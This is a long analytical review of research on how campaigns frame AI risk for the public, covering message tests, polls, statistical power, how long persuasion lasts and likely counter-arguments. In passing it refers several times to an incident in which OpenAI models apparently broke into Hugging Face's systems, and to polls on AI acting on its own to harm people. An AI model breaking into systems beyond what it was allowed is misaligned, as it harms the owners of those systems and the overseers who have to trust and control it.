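The evidence for the successful script is weak. The firm gives no group sizes or scores, and it did not assign people to scripts at random. It changed other parts of the script when it added the incident, so those changes could explain some of the improvement. The second-round participants might also have already been easier to persuade. Engagious doesn't say who paid for the work. It set out to find a persuasive case for regulation and calls its script "pro-safety", so the client probably supports such rules, and the summary is best read as advice to a campaign.

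First-round participants supported all six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign may not need to frighten voters about extinction to win their support for a kill switch. A defender of speaking directly about catastrophic risk could answer that voters may support a kill switch in a focus group but lose interest when a company says the rule costs too much, and that only those who know what the switch is for will insist on it. That is plausible, but the dial tests didn't measure how firmly participants held their views.

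### Explaining the danger as well as announcing it

ControlAI's advice is "Just tell the truth!", but a campaign still has to decide how much of the truth fits in a short message. In November 2026, MIRI launched a public campaign about superintelligence with the agency Don't Panic, including a video for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) welcomes the effort but argues that the video won't convince newcomers, because it says superintelligence threatens everything people love without defining superintelligence or explaining why it would be a threat. According to rcc, viewers already agree that extinction would be bad but don't see how a company's product could lead to the end of the world. A commenter disagrees, arguing that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of AI killing everyone.

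The Engagious tests partly support the critic. People in both rounds heard that AI might be catastrophically dangerous, and conservatives became receptive when the script also described an AI system doing something alarming. Such an example gives people a reason to believe the warning, which a famous person's opinion may not.

Probabilities are hard to convey too. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a researcher who gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction may mean that the technology is unprecedented and she is very uncertain. Most people hear the figure as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crashing, which would stop them from boarding. Campaigners who want plain speech might welcome that reaction, since the researchers do consider the risk intolerably high. But a listener who later learns how rough the estimates are may feel misled.

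Another danger is fatalism. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, Kendall-Taylor (2026) argues that it matters whether people describe AI as inevitable or manageable. He takes the FrameWorks Institute's side of the debate, which wants people to see AI as something humans design and control. In Daniel Stone's British focus groups, people who talked about machines outrunning humanity tended to be resigned. ControlAI tries to avoid this by presenting the ban together with the danger. Whether that works on the public is unknown, because no experiment described here has compared an extinction warning that includes a remedy with one that doesn't.

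### People who expect extinction and rank other issues higher

Miotti and colleagues think the main obstacle is that politicians and the public don't know that leading figures in AI worry about extinction. They write that a single honest conversation is often enough to persuade someone.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) casts doubt on this. It reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted for the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

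If 27 per cent think extinction is likely and 25 per cent think so without ranking AI highly as a voting issue, then only about 2 per cent both expect extinction and rank AI highly. That is about 7 per cent of those who expect extinction, compared with 6 per cent of voters in general. People who said that AI would probably end humanity were therefore about as likely as anyone else to treat it as an important voting issue.

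One possible explanation is that some people say yes to a dramatic question without really believing it. Others may believe it but think that no politician can do anything about it, or that it will happen long after the next election. Each explanation calls for a different message, and more information about what experts think could plausibly help only with the first. ControlAI would probably rely on repetition. It expects that the average person needs to see each key message at least seven to ten times to remember it, and its plan for a $50 million budget includes around two billion ad views. Even with that money, it puts its chance of achieving an international ban at about 10 per cent.

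The same poll also weakens the case for emphasizing personal and structural harms. If people can expect extinction without ranking AI highly, they may also worry about chatbots or jobs without ranking it highly.

### Whether the low score of extinction messages is out of date

Messages on existential risk came last in the test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025. In a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, extinction also came last among eleven harms for willingness to act. Both studies took place before the incident that changed the mood in Engagious's focus groups and before extinction became front-page news.

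In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that, according to Axios, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Some people took this as marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

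Polls later that month found widespread concern. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but its analyst said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, a position closer to frontier oversight than to the ban that MIRI and ControlAI want.

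However, most people in the earlier polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite already worried about losing control of AI, and extinction messages still came last. The questions in those polls differ too much from those in the recent polls to measure any increase in concern.

Liberals and conservatives were once about equally worried that AI would end humanity, but liberals are now much more worried. The best evidence of this change is a question tracked in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. The parties are similarly divided on AI in general, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called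 the risks of AI very serious.

The partisan gap is a problem for ControlAI, which expects the issue of extinction to avoid the usual party conflicts because nobody wants to die. People who all want to survive can still disagree about whether the danger is real. If people come to see the warning as a liberal cause, a campaign that leads with it could lose votes that frontier oversight needs in Congress. But the polls don't show that extinction messages caused the gap, and the dial tests suggest that conservatives can take the danger seriously when the evidence is a specific event.

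Rising concern also doesn't necessarily change how messages rank. Extinction messages would move up only if their appeal grew faster than that of messages about jobs and children, and worries about jobs and children have probably grown too. Kendall-Taylor cites a Gallup finding that 47 per cent of American adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27 per cent in 2024.

The old result is therefore probably still a fair guide to how a conservative voter would react to a bare statement that AI could wipe out humanity. It is a poor guide to how they would react to a message about something an AI system has already done, because in October 2025 nobody could have written one about the Hugging Face incident. Such a message may also have more potential to persuade than the headlines suggest, since most of Engagious's participants hadn't heard of the incident weeks after it happened.

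## The case that the choice of framing changes little

Research on political persuasion gives reasons to doubt that it matters a great deal whether messages lead with children, jobs, power or extinction, although people who argue over the choice assume it does. A sceptic would say that most messages for a popular rule work about equally well, that the differences between them are hard to predict, and that rankings of messages mostly reflect taste.

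Someone who says the choice of framing changes little might mean that all reasonable messages have the same effect, or that some messages work better but the kind of harm they name doesn't reliably predict which ones. The second claim is more modest and has much better evidence behind it.

### 617 campaign advertisements

Campaigns keep most of their message tests private, and the few they release may be those with flattering results. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by analysing every test of a certain kind that the company Swayable ran for American campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The data cover 146 experiments on 617 video ads from 51 campaigns, with more than 500,000 respondents. All the ads supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. Swayable randomly assigned people to watch one of the ads or an unrelated public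 service announcement, such as one about texting while driving, and then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The spread is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects, which the researchers estimated by removing the variation that chance would produce.

| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Spread between ads |
|---|---|---|
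| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential race | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If the ads' effects follow a bell curve, two ads picked at random from 2018 would differ by about 1.7 points on average, and two presidential ads by about a third of a point.

Hewitt and colleagues then looked for features that would let a campaign spot the stronger ads in advance. Research assistants coded each ad for features that consultants and academics argue about, such as whether it was positive or negative, featured a politician or an ordinary person as the speaker, aimed at anger or enthusiasm, and gave facts about policy. In 39 comparisons across elections, only one feature had a consistent and statistically significant effect. "Pushy" ads improved voters' feelings about the candidate more than other ads did in both sets of 2020 races, but they had no greater effect on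 how people meant to vote. Pushiness was also one of the features on which the assistants agreed least.

This gives the modest sceptic's view considerable support. If an approach that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020, a framing that won a message test in October 2025 may not win the next one. The researchers also cite a trial of 22 messages encouraging flu vaccination, all of which helped, by between 1 and 3 percentage points. They also cite a review of 30 meta-analyses, which found that the effect of a given wording or style varies considerably from one use to the next.

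Messages in the archive do differ in effectiveness. An ad one standard deviation above the average is about 50 per cent more effective than the average ad, which adds up over millions of viewers. In one of the researchers' simulations, a campaign with $1 million to spend wins about 5,000 votes if it runs one ad without testing, and about 1,600 more if it makes several ads, tests them and runs the best. A campaign with $5 million wins about 25,000 votes without testing and about 15,000 more with it. The researchers advise testing ads for each campaign because theories of what persuades people are so unreliable.

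That advice suits Swayable, in which four of the eight authors have a financial interest and where Hewitt worked for part of 2020. But they analysed the complete set of experiments, so nobody could leave out inconvenient results. A more serious limit for the debate about AI is that the ads were about candidates, not laws, and none of the features the researchers coded corresponds to personal or structural harm. Opinions on AI rules may also be easier to move than opinions on Donald Trump. The effects were largest and most varied in 2018, when the ads were often about less famous people, so the effects of messages on a new subject may vary more than those of presidential ads.

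In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, Swayable itself warns against comparing messages by subject. It argues that the average result for an issue mostly reflects the quality of the ads on that issue, and that the best tenth of ads persuade people whatever the issue. If that is right, the success of "AI-specific populism" in Blue Rose Research's collection of videos may owe as much to good scripts as to the subject. However, Swayable sells the testing it recommends. Its argument is also weaker if it picks the top tenth by measured results, because some of those ads will merely have been lucky.

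### How well experts predict what will persuade

Much of the argument about harm framings comes from experienced people's judgement of what audiences will respond to. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested that kind of judgement in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They asked both members of the public and people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. The professionals did no better than the laypeople, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

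In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts were correlated with the results. But every group expected the messages to work better than they did.

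Experts may have some skill at telling a good message from a poor one, at least in a field they know well, but very little at judging how much a message will achieve. Either way, an experienced campaigner's confidence that voters "won't listen" to talk of extinction, or care only about their jobs, is weak evidence. So are the psychological theories that Trippenbach and colleagues use to explain why extinction messages fail, since these are also predictions about persuasion.

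### Picking a message and being moved by it

A message that people choose as compelling may not change their minds, because they may choose one that matches what they already think. Suppose that 80 people out of 100 support a rule. Message X gives the reason most of them already have, and 70 of the 100 prefer it to message Y, but it changes nobody's mind. Message Y makes an unfamiliar argument that persuades four of the 20 people who don't support the rule. A MaxDiff test would rank X first, but a randomised experiment would find that only Y raised support, from 80 to 84 per cent.

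Something similar happened with public health messages. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated several short messages about COVID-19 as more persuasive than a standard one. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read different messages. In one experiment, all four messages tested made people more willing to follow health guidelines than no message did. But across three experiments, none of the four consistently outperformed the standard message, so higher persuasiveness ratings did not reliably predict larger effects.

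Ratings of how much people like a message can help a campaign rule out messages that everybody hates. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, which tests political messages written by AI, notes that liking a message and being persuaded by it often go together. But it adds that making people like a message more does not necessarily change their attitudes. A campaign that uses ratings to choose between two messages people like is assuming that the better-liked one will change attitudes more.

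In the MaxDiff test, jobs came first and existential risk last. The Centre for Future Generations writes in its summary of that research that jobs and children have "the highest potential to mobilize people". But a respondent who has worried about AI and jobs for two years may pick the message about jobs because it is familiar, even though she learns nothing new from it.

A dial test has a similar problem. A person who turns the dial up may have agreed with the line before the test. Dials are better for finding lines that annoy people, and Engagious used them that way to revise its script. A randomised experiment avoids the problem because respondents give their opinion of the rule and never judge the messages.

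Even an experiment can mislead if its control group reads nothing, because part of the effect may come from reminding people of the subject, which any message would do. The COVID-19 researchers noticed this only because they tested a standard message as well as a control group that read nothing. The FrameWorks Institute compared its messages about AI with no message. So did Battiston and colleagues, who found that opposing statements raised support for redistribution by similar amounts.

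### The ceiling on support for popular rules

Framing has little room to raise support for AI safety rules that most people already favour. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours binding rules on AI. Eighty-six per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans. Eighty-four per cent thought Congress should make sure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed, and 82 per cent thought companies should have to prove they can control an AI smarter than humans before building it. Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement, a format that tends to inflate support, and the poll did not randomly assign them to different arguments. Still, even a message that persuaded everyone could raise support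 for an off switch by only 14 points in such a poll.

In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about jobs raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, from 64 per cent. If it put nobody off, it won over about 19 per cent of those who would otherwise have said no. A message that won over the same share of opponents of an off switch would raise support from 86 per cent to just under 89. A message half as persuasive would raise it to just over 87. The difference of 1.3 points would be too small for most surveys to detect.

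Small gaps in support between the framings don't show that the messages are equally persuasive. Some of the similarity may come from asking about a rule that nearly everyone likes. The people who still oppose it are probably also the hardest to persuade, which would shrink the gaps further.

Researchers looking for differences between framings could ask questions whose answers have more room to change, such as how strongly people support the rule, whether they would still support it if it delayed new medicines, or whether it would affect their vote. In the survey for *The Argument*, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, so that figure has plenty of room to rise. A message that doesn't raise support above 86 per cent could still make some supporters care more.

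### How many people a ranking needs

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 3,000 people to three groups of 1,000. Support for a rule is 70 per cent among those who see no message, 72 per cent among those who see message B and 74 per cent among those who see message A. These results would not be enough to show that both messages worked, or that A worked twice as well as B.

The data don't support this. Each percentage comes from a sample, and another 1,000 people would give a slightly different one. For two groups with support of p₁ and p₂ and n people in each, the usual margin of error on the difference is:

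1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

Compared with no message, message A has an effect of 4 points, give or take 3.9, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The effect of message B is 2 points, give or take 4, so B may have done nothing. The difference between A and B is 2 points, give or take 3.9, so A could be almost 6 points better than B or almost 2 points worse, and the researcher can't rank them.

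If the true figures are 72 and 74 per cent, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in six. The weaker message would come out ahead by chance about as often. Detecting the difference four times out of five (80 per cent power) would take about 7,700 people per group.

The next table applies the same calculation to the main AI experiments. It shows the smallest gap between two groups that each experiment could detect with 80 per cent power if the question had a yes-or-no answer and about 70 per cent said yes.

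| Study | People per group, roughly | Smallest gap it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | 2,700 | 3.5 points |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 750 to 1,200 | 5 to 7 points |
| Bingaman and colleagues | 480 | 8 points |
| FrameWorks Institute | 225 | 12 points |

These figures are a little harsh, because some of the studies used finer scales than yes or no, and researchers can gain precision by adjusting for traits such as age and education. Yet typical gaps in Hewitt and colleagues' archive were below 2 points, and only the experiment by Battiston and colleagues comes close to detecting gaps that small. Its pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 2.7 points more than its balanced one, with a margin of error of about 2.5, so it could only just tell the two apart. The FrameWorks Institute divided its samples among 32 messages in three waves, so its experiments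 could find a message that did unusually well compared with no message but had little chance of ranking the good ones.

The table leaves out the MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues because it had no groups to compare. Each of its 1,063 respondents made many choices, so its ranking of 18 messages is quite precise, but the ranking shows only which messages people prefer.

Experiments too imprecise to detect a 5-point advantage for messages about children can't rule one out either, so their low precision weakens the sceptic's case as well as the campaigners'. A precise enough study is feasible. It would need three groups of 7,700, or about 23,000 people, roughly twice the sample of Battiston and colleagues. At the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues assume in their simulations, it would cost about $58,000.

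### Evidence that messages do change views on AI rules

Some experiments have changed support for regulating AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. A control group read nothing, and the others read a short text about either AI's environmental benefits, such as saving energy in buildings, or its environmental harms, such as electricity demand comparable to that of whole countries. The researchers also varied whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist.

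The negative texts lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100. They raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, from an average of 41.7 in the control group. The effects were similar on almost every outcome whether the message came from scientists or journalists.

Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, support rose from 70.8 to 73.5. This is close to the worked example above and has the same weakness. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the direction they predicted, and the increase was statistically significant (p = 0.027). It would narrowly miss significance on the more common two-sided test. The positive texts lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, but this change was not significant even on the one-sided test.

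Longer and more general messages have had a similar effect. In May 2024, a survey experiment funded by Georgia State University assigned some Americans to read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. The article about risks warned, for instance, that students might no longer learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read it rated the importance of federal AI regulation 0.21 points higher than a control group of 1,330 who read only a definition of AI. The article about benefits didn't lower the rating.

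On a 0-to-100 scale, 0.21 is 3.5 points, slightly more than the 2.7 points for the environmental texts. Both are somewhat above the average effect of the 2018 campaign ads. Reading a page about the dangers of AI appears to increase support for regulation. But each experiment compared bad news about AI with good news or no news, and the article about risks combined personal and structural harms, so neither experiment helps a campaigner choose between the two framings.

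One experiment supports a modest version of the view that framing changes little. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages to read about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the texts described the systems as if they were people, for example by mentioning "how they think", and the others gave the same facts without such language. Among the 815 participants who remained after the researchers excluded careless readers, the wording made no substantial difference to views on losing control of AI, on whether AI will replace human workers or on whether safety testing works. A separate group of 97 people changed their views substantially after reading articles about severe risks from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. The content of a text evidently mattered more than its wording.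 The researchers didn't measure support for any rule.

In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, one-sentence framings had little effect by themselves. People who read a sentence about AI's benefits and people who read one about its dangers differed in their views by only 0.17 standard deviations. Pictures of menacing film robots also had no clear effect by themselves, but combining sentences and pictures had a larger effect. Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22 out of 4, among people who saw the sentence about dangers with the film robots, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the sentence about benefits with Alexa and Siri. But these were the extremes of 16 combinations with about 120 people in each, so chance probably widened the gap.

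Bingaman and colleagues also mention nanotechnology research suggesting that framings work better when they describe specific risks to individuals than when they describe broad ones, which would favour personal harm framings. But making a risk feel closer may not increase support for a law. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments with a tool that helps people write a scenario about how a distant policy risk could affect their own lives. The scenarios made the risks feel closer, but the paper also cites earlier findings that stories about individual cases may not change attitudes to the system behind them, and that stories work best when their causes are credible and typical.

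Survey effects may also be small partly because some respondents barely read the message. When Battiston and colleagues left out the respondents who made the most mistakes on questions about the statements, the effects roughly doubled. But attentive people may be easier to persuade, and a campaign's real audience pays less attention than people who must pass a quiz to continue.

### The missing comparison of personal and structural framings

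No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to a personal or a structural harm framing and then measured their support for the same named AI rules. Battiston and colleagues tested messages about the economy but none about children, relationships or dignity. Brodeur and colleagues tested environmental harm. Social Change Lab's trial covered eleven harms, but its finding about extinction concerned willingness to act rather than support for rules. The evidence for leading with a child's injury or with lost jobs therefore comes from rankings, polls and experiments designed for other questions.

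One planned study covers part of the gap. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an entry in a public registry of social science trials, describes an experiment with videos about work and a message about the concentrated ownership of capital, both structural subjects. Its outcomes include views on AI regulation. The researchers plan to survey 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. If about 70 per cent of people already support regulation, the study could reliably detect only a gap of at least 11 or 12 percentage points between two messages. That is several times larger than any gap Hewitt and colleagues' archive gives reason to expect, so a finding of no difference would not prove the sceptic's claim.

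## How long a framing's effect lasts

Nearly all the AI experiments described so far measured opinions minutes after people read a message. A law can take months or years to pass, so a campaign needs support that lasts that long. In that time, people may forget the message, opponents may answer it, or the issue may become partisan, leading people to follow their party and ignore the argument.

### Effects that fade with time

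To measure how fast a message wears off, researchers run a survey experiment and then question the same people again days or weeks later. The usual summary is the share of the effect that remains:

share remaining = treatment effect at the later interview ÷ treatment effect just after the message

The control group has to answer both times, because news may change everyone's mind in between.

Some effects disappear within days. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people an article on campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The two versions led to different opinions that day, but ten days later the difference was gone. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in the 2006 race for governor of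 Texas, in which Rick Perry's campaign let the researchers choose at random where and when some of its advertisements ran. The heaviest advertising moved voters towards Perry by about five points, but most of that gain disappeared within a week or so.

Other effects have lasted longer. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Coppock, Ekins and Kirby gave people opinion articles arguing for libertarian policies. Readers moved about half a point towards the author's view on a seven-point scale, and roughly half of that shift remained a month later. Ekins and Kirby worked with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg, found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with a persuasive chatbot remained after a month.

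The longest-lasting effect came from doorstep conversations. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla report that canvassers in Florida talked with voters for about ten minutes and asked them to recall times when others had judged them for being different. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

Messages that make people think for longer seem to have longer-lasting effects, though these studies also differed in subject and audience. Most AI framing experiments use brief messages. In the three-country experiment on economic messages, a short warning about jobs and wages raised demand for political action by 6.7 points. If that effect faded as slowly as the effect of the chatbot conversations, about 2.4 to 2.8 points would remain after a month, but the effect of a three-paragraph statement would probably fade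 faster.

### No second interview in the AI experiments

No published experiment appears to have shown people different framings of AI's harms and then interviewed them again. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people in their Harvard audience just before and just after the talk. The average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed that it should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. The survey did not measure whether these changes lasted.

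Trippenbach and colleagues criticise extinction messages for failing to produce sustained mobilisation, but they ran their own message test over two days, with no follow-up. The idea that personal harm framings win more durable support is therefore untested. Their good rankings are not evidence of lasting support, because people can like a message and forget it within days.

Either framing's effect could plausibly last longer. A parent may remember a story about a child long after she has forgotten a statistic about wages, but she may no longer support the law the story was meant to promote. A message about a rigged economy may be less memorable, but every rent increase could remind her of it. The nearest evidence is Perez-Truglia and Yusof's antitrust experiment, in which the effects of reading about harm to consumers were still clear after a month. That favours messages about people whom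 a company has hurt, but those people were customers and the remedy was a break-up, so the result may not apply to AI safety rules.

A direct test would need a large sample. If one message raises support for a rule by 4 points and another by 2, and 40 per cent of each effect remains after a month, the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 0.8. Detecting that smaller gap four times out of five would take about 50,000 people per group, compared with 7,700 on the day people read the messages. Asking people's opinions beforehand could cut the number needed by perhaps a third, because earlier answers help to predict later ones. A big difference in durability would be easier to detect. If one message kept its whole 4-point effect and the other kept none, about 2,000 people per group would be enough.

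What people heard before an experiment began, which political scientists call pretreatment, can also affect the results. A person who has read about AI and jobs for two years may hardly react to another paragraph on the subject because the earlier articles have already changed her mind, so a small effect for a message about jobs may mean that the argument has already worked. A message about an unfamiliar subject, such as a new incident, may produce a larger effect in the survey, but that effect may overstate what will last, because opinions that change easily can also change back easily.

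### Public opinion over four months

Repeated polls show whether public opinion holds steady, though not what any one message did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys that asked identical questions. The centre interviewed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 1,241 people took part in both surveys.

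| Answer | Spring | Summer | Change, with 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulation of AI falls short | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| AI's impact on the United States will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

General views of AI and demand for regulation barely moved over four months of news. This is somewhat reassuring for campaigners, because it suggests the two-thirds majority for regulation probably doesn't depend on any one message. But all the talk about AI in those months also added little to that majority. The summer interviews ended before most people had heard about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and well before September's public argument about extinction.

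Totals can stay stable while many individuals change their answers. The centre measured the correlation between people's answers in spring and their answers in summer, where 1 would mean a perfect match. It was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centres. Some people changed their minds in opposite directions, and others probably answered a little carelessly in one of the surveys. A campaign may therefore have as many supporters in July as in March, but not all the same people.

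Data centres are the exception, with opposition rising by 12 points in four months. Opposition was about as high among people who used AI heavily (60 per cent) as among those who never used it (64 per cent), even though heavy users were much less likely to expect AI to harm the country (29 per cent against 54). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) mentions protests in dozens of states and a pause on permits for large data centres in New York and Texas. Opinion on AI can evidently change quickly when the subject is a building near people's homes, although nobody has isolated which arguments changed it.

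### Attention that comes and goes

Public support for AI rules matters less to legislators if voters have stopped thinking about AI. In January 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to Americans, according to Blue Rose Research, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. The poll for *The Argument* a few months later also found that few voters ranked AI highly.

Searches for "AI regulation" jumped after reports of Adam Raine's suicide, which suggests that news about a particular harm can raise attention quickly. But the search data that Trippenbach and colleagues published end in September 2025, so they show the start of the rise in interest but not whether it lasted. The researchers suggest that repeated surveys and campaign groups' donation and membership records would better measure lasting interest.

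The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how such bursts tend to end. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people become eager to solve the problem. Then they learn how much the solution would cost, grow bored or discouraged, and turn to something else. Attention usually settles a little above where it began. A campaign built on a tragedy may have only weeks in which legislators feel pressure, so it helps to have a bill ready. Personal stories and messages about AI accidents may be especially prone to this pattern because they depend on events. Worry about jobs may be steadier, or may rise and fall with unemployment.

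### When opponents answer

Dennis Chong and James Druckman did the best-known work on competing framings. Most earlier experiments gave people only one side of an argument, which seldom happens in a real campaign. For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they first asked people to judge the strength of possible arguments about two subjects, a plan to limit urban growth and an extremist group's wish to hold a rally. For urban growth, people found preserving open space a strong argument in favour and economic cost a strong argument against.

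They then randomly assigned other people to read one argument, the same argument more than once, or arguments from both sides. A strong argument on its own moved opinion. Two strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled out, leaving people close to the control group. Repeating a weak argument added little to its effect, and when paired with a strong opposing one, it sometimes pushed people away from the position it supported.

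An AI framing with a 4-point advantage when nobody replies may lose it when an opponent replies with a good argument, and a framing with a smaller initial effect may do better if opponents have no good answer to it. However, the researchers decided which arguments were strong partly by asking people, and people's ratings are an unreliable guide to how well messages persuade.

*Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) tested how the time between opposing messages changes their effect. When people received the messages together, the effects again cancelled out. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. A side that speaks last, or keeps speaking, therefore has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its framing. However, people who had thought carefully about the earlier message held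 on to the opinion they had formed and gave less weight to the later one.

A change in opinion can last even after people hear the opposing side. Broockman and Kalla showed the Florida voters an opponents' advertisement weeks after the doorstep conversations, and those who had had the conversations still supported a law against discrimination more than the control group did. This is encouraging for campaigners who can hold long conversations with voters, but it is little evidence that the effects of a thirty-second video would last.

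### The likely counter-messages

Opponents of AI rules have three obvious replies: the rules would let China win, they would deprive the country of useful inventions, and parents are responsible for what children do online.

The argument that regulation would slow American companies in a race with China applies mostly to oversight of frontier models. An age limit on companion chatbots would hardly affect that race, so campaigners who talk about children can mostly avoid the subject. Campaigners who talk about jobs can answer the argument by asking who would benefit from winning. When Blue Rose Research asked swing voters to choose between helping displaced workers and helping tech companies to outcompete the world, they chose the workers by 56 per cent to 23. But the pro-industry option included an admission that jobs would be lost, which a competent opponent would leave out.

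A campaign about catastrophic risk can reply that an AI system nobody controls would be as dangerous to China as to America, and ask for an international agreement. Most of the conservative men in Engagious's focus groups supported such an agreement even though they worried about China. The public's view of the race is unclear. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 43 per cent expected AI to have a negative impact on "U.S. competition with China" and 5 per cent a positive one. Some may have meant that America would fall behind, and others that the rivalry would become more dangerous.

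The argument about lost innovation is probably strongest when it is about medicine. That was the only one of 13 areas in which more people expected AI to help than to harm, by 57 per cent to 16, and Democrats and Republicans were equally hopeful. Engagious's audiences didn't believe a script that promised rapid progress in health, but it also made many other promises. Messages about concentrated power are the most vulnerable to the innovation argument, since the claim that antitrust law punishes success was so damaging in Brutger and Pond's experiments. Campaigners for rules on children's chatbots can say that the rules don't affect cancer research, but supporters of frontier oversight have a harder job, because the models that need testing may also be the ones scientists want to use.

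The natural reply to a story about an injured child is that her parents were responsible, which fits the "bad actors" habit that the FrameWorks Institute describes. The best answer is probably structural, that the company designed the chatbot to keep the child talking and her parents couldn't see the design or the conversations. Messages about jobs face a similar reply, that workers should learn new skills. No published test appears to have measured how much the parental-responsibility argument reduces support for child-safety rules, or whether naming the company's choices restores that support. A similar test of the moral-panic charge would also be worthwhile.

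### What both sides said in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections might have shown these arguments in competition, since both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants lighter regulation, drew much of its money from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company. Its main rival was Public First, a network that favours safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the network, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

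Yet neither side's advertisements mentioned AI in the earliest primaries, in Texas and North Carolina (NBC News, 2026). The advertisements were about immigration, Donald Trump and health care, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* (2026). The consultants on both sides seem to have decided that AI would not win votes. Professionals predict persuasion poorly, so their judgement isn't good evidence, but it did mean that voters in those races heard no argument about AI from either side.

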